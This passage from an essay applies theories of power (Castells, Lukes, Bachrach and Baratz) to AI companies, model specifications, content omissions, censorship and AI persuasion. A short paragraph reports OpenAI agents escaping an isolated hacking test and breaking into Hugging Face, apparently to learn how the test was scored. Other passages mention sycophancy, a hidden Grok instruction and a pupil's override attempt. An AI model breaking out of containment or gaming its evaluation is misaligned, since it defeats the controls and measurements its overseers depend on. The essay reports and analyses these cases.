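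The arrangement is less than a year old, and the dispute over Claude could still change it. Judge Lin noted that the government had kept discussing the use of Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, for sensitive work. If the Pentagon buys Mythos with both of Anthropic's restrictions in place, the company will have shown more independence than most arms suppliers have. If Anthropic drops them to get the contract, or the government compels it to, the state will have absorbed the company's power to write the rules, which mattered most in the dispute.

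## Power to program and connect networks

The power to write the rules that others work under is central to the theory of the Spanish sociologist Manuel Castells. In *A Network Theory of Power* (2011), he argues that people in modern societies exercise power mainly through networks, such as financial markets, the media and armed forces. While Mann sorts networks by the kind of power they organize, Castells is more interested in who gets into a network, what its members have to accept, and who decides what it is for.

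He defines power much as Weber does, but adds that it rests on domination built into society's institutions. He then distinguishes four forms of power with confusingly similar names.

| Form | What it is | Castells's example | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networking power | Power of insiders over people kept outside | Media gatekeepers who block a message | A company refuses to supply its model to a customer |
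| Network power | Power of shared standards over everyone who joins | Financial markets' standards, which apply to firms everywhere | Software has to send requests in the format a model's supplier accepts |
| Networked power | Power of some members over others | Editors and managers who set the news agenda | A chip maker decides which cloud companies get scarce chips first |
| Network-making power | Power to set a network's goals, or to connect it to other networks | Governments that deregulated finance from the mid-1980s | A company decides how its model should behave |

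Castells took the idea of network power from the political theorist David Singh Grewal, who argued that a standard becomes more valuable as more people use it, until the alternatives die out. AI suppliers can change their standards at short notice. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-5 and several other models to stop accepting requests on 11 December 2026. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), requests to them will then return an error. The recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input and can use tools only through OpenAI's newer interface.

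OpenAI's success has made it easier for developers to leave. Some rivals, including China's DeepSeek, accept requests in OpenAI's older format because so many programmers already know it. A widely used standard can therefore weaken the company that created it.

### Programmers and switchers

Castells thinks network-making power matters most, and divides its holders into programmers and switchers. Programmers set a network's goals and can change them. His example is media owners such as Rupert Murdoch, who decide whether a media network exists to make money, gain influence or do something else. Switchers connect networks that can be useful to each other. In one of his examples, universities give businesses knowledge and legitimacy, and in return they get resources, as well as jobs for their graduates.

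Neither role usually belongs to one person. Even Murdoch depends on investors, and Castells denies that any single elite controls all the important networks. He does warn against media tycoons becoming political leaders, and Silvio Berlusconi was both when Castells published this.

In an AI company, the programmers include the people who write the document that specifies how a model should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. These documents rank the people whose instructions the model should follow, list a few things it must never do, and describe default behaviour that customers may change. They also include examples. In one from the Model Spec, a business has set up the model as a maths tutor that gives hints but no answers, and a pupil tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints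 because the business outranks the pupil.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution also raises the concern that AI could make coups easier. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, as a soldier might refuse to fire on protesters.

Developers use the text to write and grade training examples, then adjust the model until its answers score better, so the text does not control the model as directly as code controls a calculator. Customers add their own instructions within the developer's limits. This fits Castells's view that a network has many programmers, some of whom outrank others. In his terms, the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" of Claude was an attempt to reprogram it from outside.

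Switchers in AI connect chips, data centres, capital and governments. In January 2025, Sam Altman and the heads of SoftBank and Oracle joined President Trump at the White House as he announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres for OpenAI. No one there could have put the plan together alone, because SoftBank was to find the money, Oracle was to help build the data centres, Nvidia was to supply the chips, and Trump offered emergency declarations to speed up the project.

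Castells says little about what makes a switcher hard to bypass. In Emerson's theory, a switcher has power only while the two sides it connects have no easier way to reach each other.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Jensen Huang (2026), Nvidia's chief executive at the time, announced on 3 September that the company would buy it for $12.93 billion. He said it had more than 18 million users and 3 million models. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia made that much profit about every nine weeks.

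The purchase would make Nvidia a switcher between the people who make open models and the hardware that runs them. Huang promised that the site would support every model builder and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) relays the objection that Nvidia could still make models run fastest on its own chips. Banning other chips would be an exercise of networking power. A convenient default that favours Nvidia would be closer to network power, and much harder to object to, since rivals could still use the site.

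Huang's promise to keep the site open to all models is more believable than his promise to be fair to other chip makers. Nvidia profits from keeping the first, because every open model that someone wants to run is a reason to buy a chip. It has no such reason to keep the second.

The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a "fundamental distribution point for AI", according to two unnamed people cited in *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV. Officials have also explored whether Nvidia offered bigger allocations of chips to customers who bought its networking equipment. That would be networked power, but an inquiry isn't evidence of wrongdoing, and this one may end without a lawsuit.

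Nvidia does not expect to complete the purchase until the first half of 2027, so it doesn't yet have this power. Huang then resigned in November. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, promised to keep fighting for open AI whoever runs Nvidia. Castells would expect Huang's departure to change little, because Castells thinks networks of people hold power more than individuals do. This is probably true of the power Nvidia gets from its chips, which customers need as much as before. Nvidia's link to the White House may be less secure, since it relied partly on Huang's friendly relations with Trump, whom he accompanied to China.

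### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a coding tool that lets users choose among AI models from several companies. On 14 August SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company. SpaceX, run by Elon Musk, already owned xAI, a rival of OpenAI.

Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI said it couldn't trust Musk's companies to keep to its terms, and pointed out that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* explains that xAI had used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to worry, since it competes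 with xAI and sells coding tools.

OpenAI's plan to end Cursor's access to its models used networking power, the threat of exclusion, but the threat was not very serious. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's traffic. Users could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts or used Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

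Castells cites research suggesting that as a network grows, the harm of being left out rises faster than the benefit of being in. That is plausible for a telephone system, which becomes more useful with every subscriber. But a coding tool's users need a good model and don't much care who else uses it, so being cut off by one supplier does little harm as long as others offer models of similar quality. Truell's stronger complaint was about trust, because he had regarded OpenAI as "neutral infrastructure".

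OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. It extended the deadline and announced a new agreement on 2 December, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). OpenAI's models, including the GPT-6 family, will stay in the tool, now called Grok Build, with stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their output. The threat to exclude a customer thus ended in stricter rules for including it, and Castells calls the power to impose such rules network power. Neither company has disclosed the financial terms, so it isn't clear who gave up more.

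### Whether programmers control their models

Programmers in Castells's sense can expect a network to pursue the goals they give it, but AI developers can be less sure that a model will do so. In April 2025, an update made the model behind ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, although OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against this. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings. The company had in effect programmed a second goal through that signal, and it overrode the one written in the Model Spec.

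The documents also leave many cases unsettled. In 2025 Jifan Zhang and colleagues gave 12 leading models dilemmas in which two values conflict, and found more than 70,000 on which the models differed sharply. OpenAI's models violated OpenAI's own document much more often on these dilemmas, partly because the text contradicted itself or could be read in several ways.

In a more serious failure in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly isolated test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face itself. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's staff had designed the test but hadn't asked for a break-in.

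Weber's definition covers these cases because it treats power as a probability. Developers have a good chance of getting the behaviour they want in ordinary use, and a worse one in strange situations or when their goals conflict. Castells describes a similar case in finance, where governments deregulated the markets and the result was what he calls a "global automaton", which no company or regulator controls. However, OpenAI can withdraw a model that behaves badly, an option no one has with the bond market.

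### Whether open models end exclusion

Developers don't have this control over open models, because they can't withdraw the trained parameters, or weights, once people have downloaded them. Cursor built its own coding model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Once Cursor had the files, Moonshot could not have done what OpenAI later threatened to do. Cursor could also retrain the model for its own purposes, which made Cursor one of the model's programmers.

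Governments also remain gatekeepers. UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, citing CNBC, reports that Cursor has told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it would explore dropping Chinese open models. The committees want to ban such models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts. So the pressure to drop the models came from the customer's government, without any action by the supplier.

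Websites that distribute models can also control access to them. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* describes how Hugging Face removed a modified version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 for breaking its content policy. There is no evidence that Nvidia was involved. People who had already downloaded the files could keep using them, so some bloggers advise saving copies now. But a saved copy falls behind commercial models as they improve.

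Users also need hardware. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 13.5 gigabytes when each parameter is compressed to four bits, which a good gaming computer can handle. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, so it needs around 500 gigabytes even after the same compression, and few people own a machine that can hold it. Open release therefore removes the developer as a gatekeeper but makes the owners of chips more important.

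### Chips and minds

Castells thinks communication networks are the fundamental networks, because power in every field works mainly by shaping what people think. The power of data centre owners doesn't fit this account well, because a company that can't get chips can't train a large model, whatever people believe.

The British scholar Susan Strange offers an alternative, structural power, which is the ability to shape the framework within which others have to act. She traced it to control over security, production, finance and knowledge. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) applies this idea to AI. In Herrera's account, finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes capable models possible, and capable models may or may not raise productivity. A country can use AI everywhere without controlling any of its foundations, and he gives Spain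 and Chile as examples. The scheme is conceptual and Herrera hasn't tested it against data, but it accounts for the Hugging Face purchase better than Castells does, since the company that sold the equipment could afford to buy the platform where developers meet.

Castells could reply that equipment is worth little without persuasion. Investors have to believe in AI before they pay for data centres, and Nvidia needs governments to let it sell its chips. Although Nvidia is the dominant chip maker, it still had to argue its case in public. In July 2026 Huang shared a letter signed by 25 companies that urged the US government not to restrict open-weight models too much.

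This reply works as long as there are people to persuade. Castells extends it to force, arguing that violence succeeds only when combined with influence over minds. A general has to convince his soldiers to fight, but if he uses drones that find their own targets, he has to convince only the people who keep them flying. Castells is right to look at who shapes people's beliefs when AI amplifies what they do, but owning the machines matters more when AI replaces them.

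## Power to keep issues off the agenda

Castells's gatekeepers can stop a complaint from reaching an audience, so the powerful never have to win an open dispute over it. Dahl and his fellow pluralists studied open disputes, recording who proposed or vetoed what in each decision and then counting everyone's successes and defeats. Winning such disputes is the first dimension of power. Lukes (2021), in *Power*, objects that Dahl examined only groups that had entered New Haven's politics and left out those that had tried and failed.

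The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had made a similar objection in 1962, a year after Dahl's book. They argued that power has a second face, which people exercise when they limit public debate to issues that can't hurt them. Stone (2006) describes their position as a third way, neither elitist nor pluralist.

They borrowed the term "mobilization of bias" from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. It means the values, beliefs, rituals and procedures that regularly favour some groups over others. A council that meets at ten on weekday mornings, for example, hears more from pensioners than from factory workers, even if no councillor has anything against factory workers.

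A nondecision occurs when this bias, often with the help of existing power relations, keeps a grievance from becoming an issue that somebody has to decide. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) gives the example of school administrators in a small American town who had serious grievances. They knew that rural values prevailed there, that the town settled everything by unanimous vote, and that few professionals held leading positions, so they never raised their grievances and nobody had to reject them.

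In a 1970 book, Bachrach and Baratz listed four ways defenders of the status quo can stop a demand for change. They can suppress it before anyone voices it, keep it private, block it before it reaches the people who decide, or wreck the resulting policy as officials carry it out.

### Gary and East Chicago

The best-known study of nondecisions is Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which Lukes discusses at length. Crenson compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago passed a pollution law in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962.

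Gary had a strong party organization and depended on US Steel, which had built the town, while East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organization. For years nobody in Gary raised the subject of pollution, because people expected US Steel to object. When activists finally raised it, the company's executives agreed that pollution was terrible but did nothing either way. One activist thought a fight would have helped. US Steel influenced the content of the eventual law without taking a position on it, so Dahl's method would have recorded neither a success nor a defeat for the company.

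Two towns can differ in many ways, so Crenson also analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power or kept quiet about the problem. Issues also crowded one another out. For example, cities preoccupied with business development tended to ignore air pollution.

US Steel's reputation made threats unnecessary, but the Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in “The Region”* (2018) suggests that other companies nearby were more direct. It quotes a man named Weigand, who dealt with pollution in the area, as saying that a company sometimes only had to call a councilman and mention that it could move its operation, and the rules would go unenforced.

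This complicates Lukes's reading. He assumes that Gary's residents would rather not have been poisoned, as long as clean air didn't cost them their jobs. If they thought it might, some may have knowingly put up with the smoke. US Steel would still have had power over them, but more because they depended on the company for work, as Emerson would expect, than because it controlled the agenda.

### How to observe what did not happen

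The pluralists thought nobody could study nondecisions properly. Nelson Polsby pointed out that for every event there are infinitely many things that didn't happen, and that an outside observer who picks out the important ones will probably prejudice the results. Raymond Wolfinger added that if a theory predicts that people would protest when left to themselves, and they don't protest, somebody may have used power to keep them quiet or the theory may be wrong.

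Bachrach and Baratz replied that researchers can't see a nondecision but can see the grievance and the rules that block it. Someone could have interviewed the school administrators, for instance. By 1970 they were more cautious, and wrote that nondecisions are decisions, though not always conscious ones. They also thought that researchers who find no conflict, open or hidden, have to presume that people agree.

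Lukes thought this conceded too much, because people may have used power even when that is hard to prove. In his view, a researcher needs grounds for believing that people would otherwise have acted differently, and an account of what stopped them. Crenson provided both, using East Chicago as evidence of what Gary might have done and US Steel's reputation to explain why it hadn't.

AI models are much easier to compare than towns. A researcher can ask ten models the same question in six languages, a hundred times each, and see what some leave out. This doesn't fully answer Polsby's objection, because the researcher still has to choose the questions.

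### What an AI system leaves out

More and more people get information through AI systems that read sources for them. These systems have to leave out nearly everything. One that reads ten web pages of 1,000 words each and writes a 200-word answer drops 98% of the text. A single omission therefore proves nothing, but it matters if the omissions consistently favour somebody.

| What the system does | What can disappear | What the user notices |
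|---|---|---|
| Retrieves some pages and not others | A whole source | At most, a list of the sources it used |
| Ranks what it found | Anything far down the list | Very little |
| Summarizes | An objection, or one group's complaint | Nothing, because the answer reads smoothly |
| Refuses to answer | The whole subject | The refusal itself |

Refusals are the easiest omissions to measure, but probably the least effective at keeping an issue off the agenda, because a user who gets one can look elsewhere. Lazar (2024) notes in *Automatic Authorities* that companies apply vague terms of service automatically and give users no way to appeal. He accepts that refusals are partly a safety measure, but argues that companies also use their models to govern users.

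In 1963, Bachrach and Baratz reserved the word "power" for cases where people comply because they fear a penalty. They used "manipulation", which they classed as a kind of force, for cases where people comply without realizing that anyone wants anything from them. This includes the less noticeable ways of keeping issues off the agenda. Weber's broader definition of power covers both power in their sense and manipulation.

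Different editors leave out different stories. If ten newspapers each independently have a 70% chance of ignoring a story, the chance that all ten ignore it is about 3% (0.7¹⁰). If everyone instead relies on one AI system with the same 70% chance of leaving the story out, the chance that it stays hidden is 70%. The actual difference is smaller because editors copy one another and users can choose among several chatbots.

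### Omissions by owners and states

Some omissions are deliberate. In February 2025, users discovered that xAI's instructions to its chatbot Grok included a sentence telling it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. They found it only because Grok would show them its instructions. An xAI executive said that an employee had added the sentence without approval, and the company removed it.

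Google's restrictions on its chatbot Gemini look more like Gary. In February 2024 an Indian minister accused Google of breaking Indian law after Gemini gave an unflattering answer about whether the prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. The next month, Google said it was restricting Gemini's answers about elections out of caution. It had announced this plan in December, so the minister's complaint can't be the whole explanation. But a company that operates in dozens of countries has reason to avoid subjects that might anger their governments, even if none of them asks it to. A year later, TechCrunch found that Gemini sometimes refused to name the sitting US president.

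Since 2023, China's government has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, companies need to test their models on at least 500 questions that the models should refuse, and make sure they refuse at least 95% of them. Companies also need another 500 questions that models should answer, including some about China's political system, and the models may refuse no more than 5% of these. The government apparently wants models to give approved answers on many political subjects, which attracts less attention than refusals.

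In a study published in 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, and repeated the test 100 times. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers. Pan and Xu chose sensitive questions, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use, and some of the models were already old when the study came out.

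A model can leave out sensitive material without refusing to answer. Peiran Qiu, Siyi Zhou and Emilio Ferrara (2025) gave DeepSeek's reasoning model 646 politically sensitive prompts and compared its written reasoning with its final answers. Sensitive material in the reasoning was often omitted from the answer or reworded. Bachrach and Baratz had to infer suppressed grievances from interviews, whereas Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara could see what had changed by comparing the two texts.

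Models from other countries have such gaps too. Sander Noels and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from China, Russia and Western countries, in the six official languages of the United Nations, about political figures. They counted refusals separately from answers that left out important facts. The pattern of omissions depended mostly on the audience in the provider's home country.

DeepSeek releases its models openly, so other people can try to undo its choices about what the models leave out. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's model that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 subjects censored in China. This helps people who know that the original leaves things out and are free to use a different model.

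### Bias that no developer chose

A model can also omit things because its training text omits them. Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues found that about 1.6% of the Chinese-language documents in a large open training dataset closely matched the wording of state-coordinated media. These matches were concentrated on political subjects. When the researchers gave an open model extra training on such text, its answers about Chinese leaders and institutions became more favourable. Commercial models also answered more favourably in Chinese than in English. Across dozens of countries, models gave more favourable answers about governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

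The extra training is the strongest evidence here because the researchers changed only the text. The comparison between countries is weaker because countries with little press freedom also differ in many other ways. Still, an American company that never thought about Chinese censorship may be passing some of it on to its users.

Pan and Xu's results suggest that training text isn't the main cause of refusals by Chinese models. Those models still refused more often than American ones when the questions were in English, even though their English training text would have come from a wider range of sources.

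Russian influence on chatbots is harder to measure. A network of pro-Kremlin websites called Pravda published roughly 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anybody visits the sites, and some researchers concluded that the network's real audience was AI models. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. But when Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots later that year, they found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% cited the network.

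NewsGuard had deliberately included leading questions, which probably explains part of the difference. Alyukov and colleagues also found that the citations clustered on subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. So a propagandist doesn't have to compete with the BBC if he can find subjects it has ignored. Newspapers that block AI companies from reading their articles may make this easier.

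### What search summaries do to reading

Since 2024 Google has placed AI-written summaries above many of its search results. The Pew Research Center followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that about 18% of their Google searches produced a summary. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of searches without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary only 1% of the time.

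If the summaries caused that whole difference, they reduced clicking overall from 15% to about 13.7% (0.18 × 8 + 0.82 × 15), and would reduce it by almost half if every search had one. But Google tends to show summaries for questions that a paragraph can answer, and people might have clicked less on those anyway.

Few people check AI summaries against their sources, so mistakes and omissions tend to go unnoticed. In a study published by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union in October 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 chatbot answers about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and serious sourcing problems in 31%. The broadcasters compete with chatbots for readers, so they aren't neutral judges.

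Falling traffic to news sites could also keep issues off the agenda by reducing what gets reported. A local paper that loses half its readers may stop sending anyone to council meetings, and then AI systems will have no report of them to retrieve or leave out.

### Flooding

The opposite method is to put so much on the agenda that nobody can concentrate on any of it. In Circus Bazaar, Lukes calls this "demobilization through chaos". His example is the start of Donald Trump's second term, when the president fired inspectors general, moved to end birthright citizenship and froze trillions of dollars of federal funding within days. Lukes thinks this method works by distracting people, and that what it distracts them with hardly matters. A newspaper with 20 reporters can cover only a few of these stories well.

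AI-generated text adds less to this kind of flood than its volume suggests. People paid attention to Trump's orders because a president had signed them, but they can ignore a thousand machine-written posts. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite ran a detector on 65,000 English-language web articles and estimated that AI had written about half of the recent ones. In a separate check, it found that people had written 86% of the articles appearing in Google's results. Detectors make mistakes, but most AI-written articles don't seem to reach readers.

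AI makes more difference to floods of distracting posts, which used to need many people. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated in 2017 that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year. Government employees wrote most of them. They rarely argued with critics and usually changed the subject with cheerful or patriotic remarks. At 50 tokens a post and an illustrative price of a dollar per million tokens, a model could write all 448 million for about $22,000. Using software also removes most of the risk that employees will stall or leak their instructions, as some eventually did.

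Flooding can also decide an open dispute. In June 2025 the board that regulates air quality around Los Angeles voted seven to five against rules to phase out gas furnaces and water heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments. The Los Angeles Times later reported that the campaign had used an AI-powered platform. Staff contacted a few of the supposed senders, and some said they had not written. The comments may not have changed any votes, but such campaigns make it harder to assume, as residents of Gary could in the 1950s, that a letter about air pollution came from someone who lived with it.

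When there is too much to read, people depend more on whoever sorts it for them. The companies that run search engines and chatbots therefore probably benefit most when content is easy to produce.

### Acting before anyone decides

Tumin and Edelmann (2025), in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, argue that AI has created a new face of power. An AI system forecasts likely events, ranks them, prepares responses and sometimes triggers them. By the time a person makes a visible decision, the system has already ruled out many of the options. Their examples include which patients appear as high-risk on a doctor's screen and which cases reach the top of an investigator's queue.

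A list of cases flagged by an AI system controls the agenda only if people stop looking beyond it. In 2021 researchers checked a widely used American model that warned hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model had missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, and doctors who looked only at the patients it flagged would have missed them too. But the doctors also examined patients themselves, and only 7% of all the sepsis patients were flagged by the model but not promptly given antibiotics.

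Acting early is less new than Tumin and Edelmann suggest, since Bachrach and Baratz had already described demands that are suppressed before anyone voices them. Their concept paper includes no test of its own.

Predicting who would organize opposition could help keep an issue off the agenda, though. For example, a company that raised the rent of 10,000 tenants by $50 a month would bring in $6 million a year. If a model could identify the 200 tenants most likely to organize a protest, the company could quietly exempt them at a cost of $120,000, or 2% of the gain. The other tenants would still dislike the increase, but the people who would have organized them would have no reason to. US Steel relied on a reputation that discouraged everybody, whereas this company would pay off only the likely organizers. The plan would fail if the model picked the wrong tenants or if neighbours compared their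 rents.

### When an omission counts as power

Even in Tumin and Edelmann's account, AI systems always reflect somebody's earlier choices about their design and use. Lukes's theory depends on such choices, because he thinks accusing people of using power means holding them at least partly responsible. They must have been able to act differently and to find out the effects of what they did or failed to do, even if they didn't know them at the time.

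Lukes argues that a drug company that sells a dangerous drug exercises power over its customers even if its managers didn't know about the danger, because they could have tested for it. In his view, cigarette companies did not exercise this kind of power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful.

By this standard, the Grok instruction was an exercise of power, although it isn't clear whether xAI or one employee exercised it. The Chinese government exercises power over users through its rules on refusals. Chinese developers have less freedom, but they still decide how far to go beyond what the rules require.

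Steven Lukes argued that a drug company exercises power if it sells a harmful drug whose dangers it could have discovered, but that cigarette companies did not exercise such power before anyone suspected smoking was harmful. Bias from training data may have moved from the cigarette case to the drug case. A developer in 2020 could hardly have known that state media would make its model more favorable to governments. Waight and colleagues have since shown how to check, so a developer who doesn't check is in roughly the drug company's position. Failing to check can therefore become an exercise of power even if the model stays the same.

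If a Chinese model's training text and the government's rules would each be enough to make it leave out the 1989 Tiananmen killings, removing only one of them would not change the result. Lukes still counts both as power when people are responsible for them, and here the government is responsible for both, since it controls the newspapers as well as the rules.

Lukes may be too strict in not counting omissions that nobody could have foreseen as power. A woman whose illness never appears in a chatbot's answers is just as badly off when no one is to blame. Lukes could reply that she has suffered a misfortune, and that calling it power would only lead her to look for a culprit. Once she reports the gap, however, the company knows about it and can fix it. If the company does nothing, her complaint has met the same inaction as those of the activists in Gary.

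## Power to shape what people want

The activists in Gary knew they wanted cleaner air, but nobody acted on their complaint. Lukes thought that power could also prevent such complaints by shaping what people believe and want so that they accept their situation, which is his third dimension of power. Bahrami (2025) applies the idea to AI and quotes Lukes's view that power is "at its most effective when least observable". That helps explain why the idea appeals to people and why it is so hard to prove.

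### Willing compliance

Lukes's argument in the 1974 edition of *Power: A Radical View* runs roughly as follows:

1. People can willingly go along with an arrangement that benefits somebody else, without even a private grievance.
2. Their willingness can be an effect of the other party's power.
3. The arrangement can still harm their real interests.
4. So a lack of conflict doesn't show that nobody is using power.

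Almost everyone accepts that people can comply willingly and that others influence what they want. Dahl himself wrote that leaders shape their constituents' preferences as well as respond to them. John Stuart Mill argued in 1869 that men wanted their wives to be willing slaves, not forced ones, and so raised women from early childhood to think of submission as their nature. The dispute over Lukes's view is mostly about real interests, because he needs a way to tell what people would want if nobody had shaped their preferences.

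Lukes defines people's real interests counterfactually, as what they would choose if they were relatively independent, above all of the party that may have power over them. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers have to make comparisons. They can study similar people outside that party's reach, as Crenson did with Gary and East Chicago, or times when that party's power weakened. One of Lukes's examples was the Indian caste system. Low-caste Hindus seemed to accept their rank, but when they had the chance, many converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which promised them equality.

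### A quiet valley

The best-known attempt to use this test is John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), a study of the Clear Fork Valley on the border between Kentucky and Tennessee. A British company bought most of the land there in the late nineteenth century and still owned it in the 1970s. It profited from the coal and paid little local tax, while many families were poor. Yet they rarely protested. Under Bachrach and Baratz's rule, a researcher who found no conflict would have to presume that the residents agreed with the arrangement.

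Gaventa argued that the miners' quiet came from repeated losses. Mine owners and local officials had defeated them in open conflicts, including a strike in the early 1930s. Eventually, people stopped making demands they expected to fail. Over time, many came to see their position as natural, which was easier to live with than constant helplessness. In Circus Bazaar, Lukes describes a similar progression, in which people first obey a censor out of fear and later come to believe in the censor's limits.

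Gaventa also compared the valley with other places and times. In 1969 a reformer, Joseph Yablonski, challenged Tony Boyle for the presidency of the miners' union. Miners in the district around the valley backed Boyle by a huge margin, even though his union had neglected them. Yablonski did much better in some other coalfields. In the 1970s, with some outside help, residents of the valley set up their own clinic and began to challenge the company over land and taxes. Gaventa took this as evidence that their earlier silence had not meant they were content.

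The comparison is more convincing as evidence about the miners' silence than about their beliefs. Gunmen murdered Yablonski three weeks after the vote, Boyle went to prison for ordering the murder, and a court threw out the result because of fraud. Miners who voted for Boyle may have been afraid, and some of the votes may not have been cast by the miners themselves. If fear explains most of the silence, the valley is a case of coercion and can be understood without a third dimension of power.

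### Who decides what people really want

Alan Bradshaw objected in 1976 that removing one influence leaves all the others in place. Without the company's influence, a miner would still have had his church, his union and his father shaping what he wanted. Lukes can reply that his test concerns only one party's power, so it doesn't require people free of all influence. But then the test shows only what the miner would want without the company's influence, and calling that his *real* interest requires a further argument.

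A common complaint is that the theory is condescending. Marxists used the term "false consciousness" for workers' mistaken beliefs about their own position, and an observer who applies it to contented people claims to know better than they do. If they disagree, he can treat that as more evidence of false consciousness. In Circus Bazaar, Lukes says that Donald Trump's voters support policies that work against many of their interests, such as social security and public health. A voter could answer that she knows this and cares more about immigration.

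Lukes argues in his defence that anybody, including professors, can have mistaken beliefs, and that recognizing this insults no one. Cigarette companies spent decades casting doubt on evidence that smoking causes cancer, and few people think it condescending to say that the companies misled smokers. The defence works well for beliefs about facts but less well for wants, since a smoker who knows the risk and still enjoys smoking hasn't made a factual mistake. Lukes admits that looking for hidden power can lead to unsupported accusations and conspiracy theories.

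Jon Elster argued in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that people often adjust their wants to what they can get, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Rulers may benefit from this resignation without having caused it, so showing that a company gains from what people want doesn't prove that it shaped those wants.

The political scientist James Scott doubted that this consent existed. He spent about two years in a Malaysian rice village in the late 1970s and found that poor villagers were polite to rich farmers' faces but mocked them in private, stole small amounts of grain and worked slowly. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he called what subordinates say among themselves the hidden transcript. An outsider who sees only the public performance will mistake it for agreement. Scott allowed that people might come to accept domination if they expected to hold power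 themselves one day, or if they were so isolated and closely watched that they had nobody to complain to.

Lukes replied that secret resistance by some people doesn't show that everybody else is pretending. He conceded more to his other critics, admitting in the 2005 edition that he had been wrong to define power by its exercise rather than as a capacity, and to consider only power that harms people. He also accepted that people have many conflicting interests, and that what counts as a real interest depends partly on what the researcher is trying to explain. In his 2025 preface he says that power over others may help them, harm them or do neither.

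This last change makes the theory much easier to apply, because a researcher can show that a company has power over people's wants without proving that those wants are bad for them. The researcher needs to establish people's real interests only to claim that the power is harmful.

### What one conversation can do

AI systems are good at changing opinions in a single conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss politics with one of 19 models. In each conversation, the model tried to move the person toward one of 707 positions the researchers had chosen. People rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved ratings about 12 points further toward its position than in a control group.

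Tailoring the argument to the person, which many commentators fear most, added less than half a point on average. Giving people more information worked better. When told to argue with facts and evidence, this version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims in a typical conversation, but the share that were accurate dropped from 78% to 62%. A small open model became about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o once the researchers added software that picked the most convincing of several draft replies, so such persuasion doesn't require a leading company's best model.

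AI is more persuasive than skilled humans in text conversations. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. This advantage disappeared when the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, which suggests that it persuades better mainly by giving people more to read.

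In another test by the same team, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised giving by about 21 pence compared with a control group. Canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

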